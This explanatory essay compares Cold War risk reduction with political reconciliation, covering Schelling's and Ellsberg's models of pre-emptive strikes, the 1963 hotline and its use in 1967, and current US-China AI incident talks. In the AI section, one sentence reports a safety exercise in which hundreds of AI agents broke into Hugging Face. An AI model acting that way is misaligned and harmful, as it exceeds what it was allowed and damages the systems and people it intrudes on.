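# Risk reduction and strategic reconciliation between rivals, from the Cold War to AI competition

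## The two aims and where the distinction comes from

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install a direct line between their heads of government. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the hotline described it as a link "for use in time of emergency". The two governments agreed only that an accident or a misreading should not start a war, and neither conceded anything in their disputes. Both kept building nuclear weapons against each other, and Germany stayed divided between their alliances.

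Risk reduction measures, such as the hotline, make accidental, mistaken or unwanted conflict less likely while a rivalry continues. Strategic reconciliation is a political settlement after which rivals no longer treat each other as likely enemies. Since the 1950s, scholars and officials have argued over whether two states can make their rivalry safer without first settling it.

### What each aim is for

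Risk reduction aims to prevent inadvertent war, a war that neither side wanted and that both could have avoided without giving up their core interests. Such a war might begin with a radar false alarm, an officer acting against orders, or a government that attacks because it wrongly believes it is about to be attacked. The remedies are mostly technical: a direct line between capitals, advance notice of military manoeuvres, rules for ships and aircraft that meet at close quarters, and weapons that commanders can safely hold back. Success is hard to observe because nobody can be sure that a war would have followed without these measures. The evidence is indirect and consists mainly of crises that end without fighting even though the underlying dispute continues.

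Strategic reconciliation addresses the underlying quarrel over territory, ideology or dominance that might lead a government to choose war deliberately. Its means are political and include agreed borders, recognition, troop withdrawals and sometimes a change in what one of the governments wants. When it succeeds, people stop worrying about vulnerability to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), noted that American specialists never worried about the vulnerability of British forces to an American attack, or even to a French one. Those forces were vulnerable, but there was no quarrel that could have made their vulnerability dangerous.

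A partial settlement falls between the two aims, resolving one dispute but leaving the wider rivalry in place. A deal over Berlin, the divided city inside communist East Germany, could remove one likely cause of war without affecting the missile competition. Like reconciliation, it would settle a political question, but the two sides would remain enemies.

A rivalry can continue even when several such agreements make it seem over. Détente, French for "relaxation," was the easing of US-Soviet tension from roughly 1969 to 1979. In that decade the superpowers signed arms treaties, traded grain and docked their spacecraft in orbit, but they also backed opposing sides in wars in the Middle East and Africa and kept thousands of warheads aimed at each other. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended what remained of détente.

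The aim people favour depends a good deal on what they think causes wars. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) traces several rival programmes to disagreement about the causes of war. People who blame arms manufacturers and their allies in government tend to want disarmament. People who blame aggressive states want agreements that keep weapons out of dangerous hands and preserve the advantage of countries they trust. Risk reduction makes most sense to people who think fear and error can also start a war, even between governments that would both prefer peace. Scholars have never settled which of these views is right.

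### Deterrence, and the fear that comes with it

The argument for risk reduction grew out of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would do the attacker more harm than the attack could do it good. Nuclear weapons gave deterrence a new importance. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. By that standard, a country's forces served most of their purpose if the country could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker.

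But arming for safety creates what theorists call the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, describes the usual sequence. When states that distrust each other learn of a rival's weapons programme, they assume the worst and respond with a programme of their own. The resulting arms race raises tension, makes crises more frequent or more severe, and may end in war, even if both states wanted only protection.

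In a crisis the same problem can develop within hours. Suppose that each side keeps its bombers on open runways, where a surprise attack could destroy them. Once war seems likely, each government knows that its bombers will be far more useful if it attacks first, and that the other government knows this too. Either might then attack only because it fears being attacked. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain enough from striking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis. Missile submarines contribute to it because they can hide at sea, so their commanders lose little by waiting.

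Governments can also lower the fear without limiting weapons or forces, by using confidence-building measures. These are steps, such as advance notice, observation or contact, that show a rival what one's forces are doing. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes them as voluntary, non-binding and intended to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. For example, a general who was told of an exercise a month in advance has less reason to take its columns of tanks for an invasion.

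### The disarmament debate of the 1950s

Little of this was familiar in the 1950s. Most people then regarded military policy and disarmament as separate, if not opposed, subjects, and supporters of disarmament tied it closely to politics. According to Jervis, some of these supporters believed that disarmament could only follow a general reduction of conflict between the superpowers, but more believed that disarmament would itself improve political relations. Larsen gives only the first belief as the general assumption of the period. On either view, weapons and hostility would rise and fall together, which left little room for an agreement between governments that expected to remain enemies.

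There was a serious case for waiting until political hostility ended before cutting arms. Robert Bowie, the director of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, set it out in order to answer it in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The argument was that armies merely reflect political hostility, so regulating them while it lasts is futile, and once it ends, nations will feel safer and cut their forces anyway. Opponents of any agreement added that the Soviet Union would not keep its word. They could point to Poland and the Baltic states, which Moscow had overrun or absorbed in 1939 and 1940 in breach of its non-aggression treaties with them.

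By contrast, those who wanted to disarm first thought that armaments were the major cause of conflict, so reducing everyone's weapons would bring peace.

The politics of the decade made it harder to take a position between the two. In the United States, Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists was recent, and claiming that the country shared interests with Moscow could sound soft on communism. Both governments publicly offered plans for general and complete disarmament, but Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, observes in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) that each side ordered the steps in its plan so that the other would refuse.

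The practice of negotiating risk reduction and disarmament as one package lasted into the talks that produced the hotline. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, in July 1962 the Soviet Union proposed notice of large military movements and better communication between leaders, but only as part of its programme for complete disarmament. That December, after the Cuban crisis, the United States suggested that governments could adopt such measures separately.

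### Schelling and Halperin's case for cooperation between enemies

By then the American suggestion had a theory behind it. Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, had published an essay in the 1960 issue of Daedalus, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which began from the recent official interest in safeguards against surprise attack. Schelling pointed out that such safeguards protect each side's power to retaliate, and so presuppose that both will keep their nuclear weapons. They might even require more weapons, or more expensive ones. They were therefore not a form of disarmament, though diplomats still treated them as one.

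Schelling argued that enemies had reason to cooperate because a Soviet gain need not be an American loss, and both countries could lose together. A large advantage from striking first makes war more likely, which is bad for both countries even though both have the advantage. Each therefore benefits from giving up some of its capacity for surprise attack if the other does the same. Both also want to avoid false alarms, panic, and being dragged into a war by a third country, and both might like to save money on preparations that cancel each other out. The one exception he allowed was a Soviet Union that had already decided to attack.

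This reasoning does not rely on trust. Schelling thought that pretending to trust each other would get in the way, since two governments were unlikely to see their common interest clearly until both could admit how deeply they distrusted each other. He suggested that ancient despots may have managed this better. They swapped hostages, drank wine from the same glass and even exchanged spies so that authentic information would reach the other court, all "while hating and distrusting" one another. He allowed that a marriage arranged for such cold-blooded reasons might let some affection grow in later generations, but his argument did not depend on it.

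As a result, nobody could judge a proposal by counting weapons. A reconnaissance satellite could warn a defender of an attack or give an attacker a list of targets, and whether to ban it depended on which use mattered more. Schelling made a similar point about information by supposing that each of two rivals feels safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles. They can stop building at a modest level if both know the true numbers, but if they have to guess, each must build against its own worst estimate, and no total is obviously enough. Real arsenals do not follow such a neat ratio, as Schelling admitted, and figures that reassure a rival may also help it choose targets.

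Schelling proposed that Washington and Moscow prepare for accidents by working out beforehand who would contact whom after a false alarm, what evidence would calm the other side, and where inspectors would have to live to reach a suspicious site within hours. He thought some measures needed no treaty. Both countries had by then gone some time without testing nuclear weapons, despite having no formal agreement. Each probably expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too, and Schelling already counted this restraint as arms control.

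In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin, a younger scholar whom he had brought to Harvard, developed these ideas in a book, *Strategy and Arms Control*. They used "arms control" for military cooperation between potential enemies, whether or not it reduced the number of weapons, and gave it three objectives:

- avoiding a war that neither side wants;
- reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition;
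- limiting the scope and violence of war if it comes anyway.

Most specialists have ranked avoiding war as the most important aim of arms control. Brodie argued in 1976 that arms control should instead concentrate on saving money, because a Soviet-American war was so improbable and its destruction so hard to limit.

The book also presented arms control as part of national defence. Schelling and Halperin called it an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy", in a passage that Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). On this view, a defence ministry should want arms control for the same reasons that it wants secure missiles. Schelling's article *The Future of Arms Control*, published in the same year as the book, uses game theory to express the underlying idea that military preparation and even war are not zero-sum, so one side's loss does not automatically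 equal the other's gain.

Jervis later reduced this body of thought to two postulates. The one he called fundamental is that hostile states almost always share important interests in military policy. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about something. The new claim was that they had major reasons to cooperate over their armed forces, where their interests would seem to conflict most. The second postulate is that arms control and a country's own security policy are not opposed to each other.

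Both postulates rest on Brodie's view of what armies are for. If American leaders believed their country was safe only when it could defeat the Soviet Union at every level of fighting, and Soviet leaders believed the same about the United States, only one country could be secure at a time. Each would then see a measure that made both sides' missiles harder to destroy as a threat. Jervis concluded that arms control is pointless or even dangerous for governments that think this way. Whether enemies have a common military interest therefore depends partly on their military doctrines, which vary between governments.

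Other contributors to Daedalus tried to show that the political objections could be met. Bowie granted that Soviet promises were worth little by themselves, but he argued that modern weapons had become "a separate source of tension and danger", apart from the quarrel that had produced them, and that Moscow could be relied on to follow its own interests. He concluded that negotiators should write agreements that each side would gain more by keeping than by breaking. The mathematician Donald Brennan thought that a general system for settling disputes between nations would take a long time to build, if it could be built at all. He thought it would be profoundly useful to avoid a major nuclear war in the meantime, even with Berlin and Algeria unresolved.

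William Fox, a political scientist at Columbia University, wrote that if trust between the blocs ever came, it would be a consequence of arms control and not a condition for it. He compared a great power entering an agreement to an elephant on a bridge that might not hold, which moves one foot at a time and keeps the way back open. But he also wrote that no plan would work if either side insisted on dominating the world instead of on being secure. So even the advocates of separating arms from politics, who required neither friendship nor a settlement, still needed a rival that would accept security as enough.

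Larsen reports that many disarmament campaigners regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause for abandoning the goal of a world without weapons. Schelling had conceded that stable deterrence was a poor second best to a peaceful, disarmed world, but he cared more about how it compared with war. He also doubted that disarmament would be as safe as it sounded, because when every country has few weapons, one that secretly builds a few more gains a great deal.

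A more lasting criticism came from people who accepted that enemies could cooperate but questioned how much it could achieve. Jervis himself thought that political conflicts cause most wars and that the arms controllers had paid too little attention to those conflicts. The historian James Cameron has since urged leaders to make arms control part of a broader strategy of political accommodation, which would bring the two aims back together.

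### Why the argument has returned with AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents while competing for the lead in the technology. Much of that competition is over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Companies use these models to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, for instance by writing code and operating other software. Agents sometimes do harm that nobody ordered. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a safety exercise in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Washington also maintains chip export controls, which restrict the sale abroad of the advanced processors needed to train and run frontier models. Lonergan considers the new channel a confidence-building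 measure because it would not restrain either country's AI development or alter the balance between them. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a commentary in the South Korean newspaper The Korea Times, argues for keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest. It reports a fear in Beijing that AI safety will become another tool for holding China back, as export controls already are. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, calls a September meeting between the two governments a success because both committed themselves to further talks. But he predicts that the substance will come only after they have built mutual trust, an order that Schelling thought unnecessary in 1960.

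## How an unwanted war can start, and what each aim changes

Schelling's case for cooperation between enemies assumes that fear can start a war between two governments that would both prefer peace. He tried to work out how this could happen in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960).

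### Fear of the other side's fear

The chapter opens with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. The burglar would prefer to leave quietly, and the householder would gladly let him. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks this and will therefore fire in self-defence. Each further guess about the other man's guesses adds a reason to shoot first, although neither wants a fight.

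Two nuclear powers are in the same position when attacking by surprise gives an advantage. Each may be slightly tempted to strike first, but not enough to attack for that reason alone. Schelling asked whether fear of the other side's fear could multiply that temptation until one side attacked, even if both governments reasoned correctly.

He first answered that it could not. He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, whether through madness, a mistake or a hidden preference for war, and assumed that both players knew both chances. Peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If each player's chance is 20%, a joint decision to wait is worth 0.64 to each on average, while attacking a player who has decided to wait is worth 0.4, so both wait. If each chance is 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking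 0.1, so both attack.

With these payoffs, the threshold is a 50% chance that a player attacks through madness or error. If both players are below it, neither has anything to fear beyond that original chance. If even one is above it, the other attacks in self-defence, the first expects this, and both attack. Fear does not build up gradually between calm, fully informed players.

When a burglar and a householder are both nervous, each makes the other more afraid. The burglar sees the householder's hand shake and becomes more likely to fire, which frightens the householder further. Schelling thought this was more physiology than strategy, so he looked for a similar process between calm governments and found it in their warning systems. A radar crew can mistake bombers for seagulls, or seagulls for bombers. For a given amount of money, a rule that makes the first error rarer generally makes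 the second more common. A government that becomes more afraid of attack has good reason to tell its crews to act on weaker evidence, but this also makes it more likely to launch its own forces by mistake. Its rival is then in greater danger and lowers its own standard of evidence, which gives the first government a reason to lower its standard again. Depending on the numbers, the process may level off or keep escalating.

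Both governments would be safer if they agreed to react more slowly. In a case Schelling considered, they would do best with no warning system if they were equally likely to attack deliberately, had to have identical warning systems, and valued peace above even a successful surprise attack. But neither could check that the other was keeping the agreement, because much depends on how long an officer would wait to be sure, and inspectors cannot observe that.

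Schelling therefore suggested measures that both sides could see. Each country might build forces that are poor at surprise attack, or spend more on making its alert systems accurate. The richer country might also pay to improve its rival's alert systems. He compared the two countries to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

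### Accidents and decisions

Most people in 1960 imagined an unwanted war more concretely. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had hinted that a radar operator might mistake a meteor for a missile, and novelists had described wars that began with a stray bomb or a rogue general. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, complained that it was easy to picture the accident but hard to trace how it would lead to war. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, for example, bombs fall on Naples, Tel Aviv and Washington, and somebody has a few minutes to decide how to respond. "Accidents do not cause war," Schelling wrote. "Decisions cause war." An accident can trigger such a decision, so a government that wants to avoid war has to think about how its rival will respond to an accident, as well as how to prevent accidents.

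A meteor mistaken for an attack could lead a sane government to strike only if waiting is dangerous, as it is for a country whose bombers sit on open runways. If a government loses nothing by striking an hour later, it can use the hour to look for better evidence that war has begun.

Schelling concluded that deterrence has to make starting a war look worse than waiting, even to a leader who fears that the other side may be about to start a much worse one. Some threats instead encourage an attack. The damage that the United States could do by striking first does not deter a frightened Soviet leader, because he can hope to escape some of it by striking before the Americans do.

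A policy can therefore cause more accidents and still make war less likely. Some people alleged that keeping American bombers in the air around the clock would cause more accidents, and Schelling accepted this for the sake of argument. But with part of the force safely in the air, the United States would have less reason to act on an ambiguous radar signal, and the Soviet Union would have less reason to expect a hasty American attack.

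He also did not think that cutting arms budgets would necessarily prevent accidents. Reliable communications and careful command procedures cost money, so a smaller budget may leave weapons less protected against malfunction and mischief.

Even a good warning system can make it harder to decide whether to launch. A missile force that can launch within fifteen minutes of an alarm may deter an attack, but when the alarm sounds, its commander must either launch and risk starting a war by mistake, or wait and risk losing the force. A commander whose missiles can survive an attack, such as those on submarines, doesn't face this choice.

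### A small model of the decision to strike

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, reduced the choice between striking and waiting to a few lines of arithmetic. The version below simplifies his, and its numbers are only an illustration. Four quantities matter to a government in a crisis:

- P is the value of continued peace;
- S is the value of striking first;
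- R is the value of being struck first;
- p is the chance, as the government sees it, that its rival is about to attack.

If the government strikes, it gets S. If it waits, it gets R with probability p and P with probability 1 − p, so waiting is worth (1 − p)P + pR on average. As long as peace is better than being struck first, striking looks better when

p > (P − S) / (P − R).

Ellsberg called the figure on the right the "critical risk". If P is 0, S is −80 and R is −100, the threshold is 80/100, or 0.8, and the government prefers to strike only if it puts the chance of an attack above 80%. Either war would be a catastrophe, but a government that is almost certain of being attacked may still strike first because that would make the war somewhat less terrible.

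Suppose this government has a warning system that sounds in 90% of real attacks and in 5% of quiet periods. In ordinary times, the government puts the chance of an attack at 1%. Out of 1,000 such occasions, 10 would be real attacks, and the alarm would sound in 9 of them. It would also sound in about 50 of the 990 quiet periods. An attack is therefore coming in only 9 of the roughly 59 cases when the alarm sounds, or about 15%, so the government waits.

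In a severe crisis, the same government might put the chance of attack at 20% before any alarm. Out of 1,000 such occasions, 200 would be attacks, with 180 setting off alarms, and 800 would be quiet, with 40 setting off false alarms. An alarm therefore raises the believed chance of attack to 180 in 220, or about 82%, which is above the threshold. The radar is as accurate as before and the alarm may still be false, but the government now prefers to strike.

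The government may still have time for a check, such as a call to the rival's capital or a look at another radar station. Suppose the check gives a reassuring result 80% of the time when no attack is coming and 20% of the time when one is. It would then reassure the government in 32 of the 40 false alarms and 36 of the 180 real ones. After a reassuring result, the government's estimate of the chance of attack falls to 36 in 68, or about 53%, and it waits, though it is still badly frightened.

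The check helps only because an attacker would find it hard to fake the reassuring result. A government planning a surprise attack would also say on the telephone that it was planning nothing. If it would give the same assurance whether or not it planned to attack, the assurance carries no information, and the belief stays at 82%.

Schelling's 1960 essay therefore proposed observers as well as talk. Each country would have observers ready whom the other could invite, in an emergency, to see for themselves and report home. Governments that would never accept such scrutiny in ordinary times might accept it briefly if both were trying to end a crisis. Ending it could also be dangerous, because once both sides have their forces on full alert, the first to relax gives the other a good opportunity to attack. But staying on alert makes further false alarms more likely. Schelling thought governments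 should plan beforehand how to stand down together.

A rival can also make the government slower to strike by making its own forces harder to destroy, which raises the government's threshold. If the rival moves its missiles to submarines, a first strike destroys few of them, and S might fall from −80 to −95. The threshold then rises to 0.95, and an alarm that produces a belief of 82% no longer leads to an attack, even without a check. If striking first has no advantage, so that S equals R, the threshold is 1.

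The same logic applies outside military affairs. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes a proposal to guarantee white residents of Rhodesia a fair price for their property if they left the country. Many were willing to stay as long as most others did, but if many left at once, the last to leave would get the least for their property. The guarantee would reduce the loss from leaving late, so residents would have less reason to leave early and would be more likely to stay.

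Ellsberg used the critical risk to argue against placing American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A well-planned Soviet attack could destroy these missiles on the ground, so they would hardly lower the value to Moscow of striking first. But they would do great damage if the United States struck first, which would lower Moscow's R. If R fell from −100 to −125 and S stayed at −80, Moscow's threshold would drop from 0.8 to 0.64. The missiles would also make a first strike more attractive to Washington, so Moscow might raise its estimate of p. Moscow would then need less evidence before attacking and would be more likely to think it had enough.

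### When peace itself looks bad

P has stayed at zero so far, which hides a problem that Jervis raised in 1991. The standard account of crisis stability compares striking first with being struck first, and leaves out how a state expects to fare if peace lasts. That expectation is irrelevant only if war is certain. A satisfied, optimistic state may hold back even when striking first has a large advantage, while one that is deeply dissatisfied, or expects its position to deteriorate badly, may rationally attack for a slight advantage.

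Ellsberg's arithmetic did include the value of peace, and he listed events that could lower it for Moscow, such as losses in a limited war, a shift in alliances or an uprising at home. Most analysts overlooked this part of the arithmetic. Soldiers had made a similar mistake long before nuclear weapons. Jervis's 1978 article quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the results if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It did not mention the case in which neither built.

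Suppose a government expects its rival to dominate the region within ten years, so P is −60. With S at −80 and R at −100, the threshold falls to 20/40, or 0.5. The reassuring check that lowered the believed chance of attack to 53% is no longer enough, and the government strikes. A second independent check as good as the first could still prevent the war by lowering that belief to about 22%. An alarm can also trigger a strike in a much milder crisis. With P at zero, an alarm takes the government past its threshold only if the government already puts the chance of attack above about 18%, but with P at −60, about 5% is enough.

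If S also rises to −50, perhaps because the rival's missiles will be easy to destroy for another year, striking is better than peace even if the government is certain that no attack is coming. More evidence or a hotline would not help, because there is no misunderstanding to clear up. A state starts a preventive war like this one because it expects the future to be worse, whereas it starts a pre-emptive war because it believes an attack is imminent.

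The table shows what the government would do in a crisis that begins with a believed chance of attack of 20%.

| Situation | P | S | R | Threshold | After the alarm (82%) | After the check (53%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0 | −80 | −100 | 0.80 | Strike | Wait |
| Rival's forces are harder to destroy | 0 | −95 | −100 | 0.95 | Wait | Wait |
| Rival adds vulnerable missiles | 0 | −80 | −125 | 0.64 | Strike | Wait |
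| Peace looks bad | −60 | −80 | −100 | 0.50 | Strike | Strike |
| Peace looks bad and a first strike is tempting | −60 | −50 | −100 | None | Strike | Strike |

Ellsberg warned against assuming that peace would look better than a first strike, even with nuclear weapons on both sides. He cited the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's point that American forces might be so vulnerable to surprise attack that their retaliation would do less damage than Russia had suffered in the past. Secure missiles would remove the temptation to strike first by lowering S again. They would do this through deterrence, making war more terrible for the side that started it, so the state would still have as much reason as before to dread the future.

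Where war is less ruinous, removing the advantage of surprise may not be enough. If S and R are both −50, striking first gains nothing, but war still looks better than a peace valued at −60. Japan's leaders may have seen their position in 1941 roughly this way. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, criticises Cold War strategists for treating Pearl Harbor as a bolt from the blue. The United States had demanded that Japan leave its pact with Germany and Italy, give up its gains in Southeast Asia and abandon its holdings in China, and both governments understood that this made war very likely. The choice of Pearl Harbor surprised American commanders, who had thought an attack on the Philippines far more likely. Better warning might have saved ships, but the essay argues that only different diplomacy could have avoided the war.

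That diplomacy would probably have required Washington to make peace more attractive to Tokyo by accepting some of Japan's conquests, at the expense of China and others. Concessions can also fail. Jervis notes that British conciliation in the 1930s tried to take full account of what the other side said it needed for its security, but also ended in war. Even after a generous settlement, P remains a forecast. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that accepts today's terms may still fear what a later government of its rival will do.

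Risk reduction aims to lower p and narrow the gap between S and R. A direct line or an observer can lower p after a false alarm, and forces that are hard to destroy narrow the gap. Reconciliation aims to raise P, making continued peace worth more to a state that might otherwise choose war. It usually lowers p as well.

Jervis's 1978 article gives a similar list, using the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but anyone who doubts the others may chase a rabbit instead. Cooperation becomes more likely when the stag is worth more, when a deserted hunter loses less, when a deserter gains less, or when each hunter expects the others to stay. These correspond to P, R, S and p. A hunter who will starve without food that day may chase the rabbit even if he trusts the others and would rather have the stag.

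### What the model leaves out

The model gives a government only two choices, although a frightened government can sometimes back down instead. It may therefore overstate the danger of a first-strike advantage. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) analyzes games that are completely stable even though striking first has an advantage. Powell concluded that the usual reasoning focuses too narrowly on that advantage, which is only one of several interacting factors.

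The model also leaves out domestic politics, because it treats each country as a single person. Schelling noticed that this matters even if everyone in the government is rational. A cabinet might decide by vote, with some ministers willing to attack at a lower level of danger than others, and chance determining who is absent that day. As the danger grows, so does the probability of a majority for war, and the rival has to allow for that. Fear can then build up gradually between the two governments, as it does between the householder and the burglar. A leader's P may also differ from the country's. One who expects to lose power in an uprising may value continued peace much less.

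A government with allies to protect may want its rival to think it could strike first. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, where Soviet conventional forces were stronger, and that promise depended partly on a threat to use nuclear weapons first. The strategist Herman Kahn argued that a more effective American first-strike capability would discourage Soviet provocations short of an all-out attack. Ellsberg opposed such a policy, which in his framework would lower America's threshold and make Moscow more afraid of being attacked. A government with exposed allies may therefore refuse to close the gap between S and R, even though doing so would make a crisis safer.

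Third countries are another difficulty, because two rivals that want to make their alert systems less sensitive may still need sensitive ones to guard against someone else. Schelling compared the rivals to two armed watchmen in a dark building. Each would be safer if both were slower to shoot, but either might meet a real burglar and need to shoot quickly.

The model also does not allow for bluffing. It assumes that both sides want to keep p low, but a government may raise its rival's fear on purpose. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling himself advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to increase the risk to the Soviet Union rather than to win a battle. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, this meant being prepared to launch a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw that if the United States used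 three weapons, the Soviet Union might use six and the United States twelve, until one side decided that it was better to strike first with everything. A threat that both governments understand as bargaining could therefore produce the belief that makes a first strike look sensible.

Finally, leaders do not always control their forces. Ellsberg wrote that deterrence could fail through impulsive behaviour, poor coordination or unauthorised action by subordinates, even if the calculation favoured waiting. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft against Moscow's wishes. Jervis writes that this convinced Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to continue. A direct line would have let Khrushchev explain that he had not ordered the shot, but he could not have guaranteed that another officer would not fire.

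## How the hotline and the naval incidents agreement worked

Moscow and Washington had no direct line in October 1962. Official messages between them typically took about six hours to arrive, and both governments sometimes used go-betweens such as television correspondents, who were quicker. American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode the 3,000-word letter in which Khrushchev first offered a way out of the Cuban crisis. By the time they had drafted a reply, a tougher letter had arrived, demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. White House advisers thought afterwards that faster communication could have ended the crisis sooner.

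### A line for emergencies

Schelling had suggested a remedy in 1958. According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), he and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, proposed to American officials that the two leaders have a direct link. Gorkin raised the idea with Khrushchev and Kennedy in 1960, and both were interested. The United States formally proposed the link in April 1962, but the talks stalled until after the Cuban crisis.

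According to the State Department's account in *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the American paper that revived the talks that December suggested reserving the line for a military crisis that appeared to threaten one of the two countries directly and was moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. The United States saw no need to list every such situation in advance, so each leader would decide for himself what counted as an emergency. When the two governments signed the agreement in June 1963, Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step".

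Most of the *Memorandum of Understanding* concerns equipment. Each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters, machines that print messages typed at the far end of a telegraph line. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and the receiving side translated. Messages travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The United States sold the Soviet Union the coding machines. These used a one-time pad, a random key that both ends use once and then discard, so neither country had to show the other its more sensitive codes. Each country prepared the keys for its own messages on tape and delivered them through the embassies.

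The hotline was originally proposed as a telephone line, but the red telephone shown in films and election advertisements never existed. Simon and Simon explain that officials came to prefer text because a conversation might make war more likely, through a hasty decision, an outburst, a clumsy phrase or an interpreter's mistake. A leader can read a typed message twice and ask for advice before answering.

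Operators tested the line every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. The first American test, on 30 August 1963, was the typist's sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, and a Soviet diplomat later asked the US secretary of state what it meant. After that the Americans sent passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and a first-aid manual, and the Soviets sent Chekhov. The American staff avoided *Winnie-the-Pooh* in case Moscow read a story about a bear as a comment on Russia. The tests were useful because the cable was easy to break. A bulldozer driver cut it near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up.

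Although the hotline only carried typed messages, it had political opponents. In its 1964 platform, the Republican Party complained that the Kennedy administration had opened a hotline with a sworn enemy before opening one with a proven friend. The party also compared the administration's policy to the 1938 Munich agreement, in which Britain and France gave in to Hitler.

### Reassurance and bargaining in June 1967

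Neither government sent a substantive message over the hotline until 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria and the United States supported Israel, so each superpower had reason to fear that the other would join in. The State Department's *217. Editorial Note* counts 20 messages between President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, by the war's end on 10 June.

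The American operators had apparently asked their colleagues in Moscow how to address Kosygin, and Johnson's first message in the exchange went out to "Comrade Kosygin". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, describes the mistake in the State Department's *245. Memorandum of Conversation*. He later learned that the Soviets had wondered whether the president was making fun of them.

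The line came closest to its intended use on 8 June, after Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the *Liberty*, an American naval ship off the Egyptian coast. Israel apologised and called the attack a mistake. American carriers in the Mediterranean were sending aircraft to the scene, which a Soviet or Egyptian radar crew might have mistaken for the start of an American attack on Egypt. Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate and asked him to inform the right people. Kosygin replied within about an hour that he had passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Thompson thought this was the right way to use the line and recalled that it made a big impression on the Russians.

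The message was less accurate than Johnson's advisers probably realised. Martin (1967) had authorised the pilots to use force, including destruction, to protect the ship (*206. Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet (Martin)*). The fleet had then recalled the aircraft at 10:40 a.m. Washington time, 37 minutes before Johnson's message left. An American official had also telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington with the same news at 10:15, an hour before the hotline message. The hotline message had the advantage of going to Kosygin himself in the president's name.

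Johnson also used the line to answer a false Egyptian claim, repeated by Soviet newspapers and radio, that American aircraft were taking part in the war. On 6 June, in *175. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, he complained that it did not help to call the United States a participant in aggression, and added that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. According to Simon and Simon, American diplomats had already made the same complaint with little effect, but after Johnson's message Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had attacked Egypt. The ships reported that they had not, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet press.

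Johnson's denial was credible because the Soviet navy was watching the carriers and could check it. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported, so American diplomats kept rebutting a story that Moscow had privately dropped. Johnson raised the story again the next day, after mobs had attacked American embassies and seven Arab countries had broken off relations.

The line was much less useful for bargaining. On the night of 5 June the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, decided to ask for a ceasefire and a withdrawal to the old armistice lines. Its message went out ten hours later. Johnson replied by suggesting that Moscow support an American draft resolution at the United Nations that also called for a ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal. Kosygin did not answer for more than eight hours. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador in New York, Nikolai Fedorenko, agreed to a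 ceasefire without any withdrawal. Thompson recalled that White House officials were elated, because they would probably have accepted a ceasefire with a withdrawal, which was better for Moscow's allies. He attributed the result to "a communications problem" on the Soviet side.

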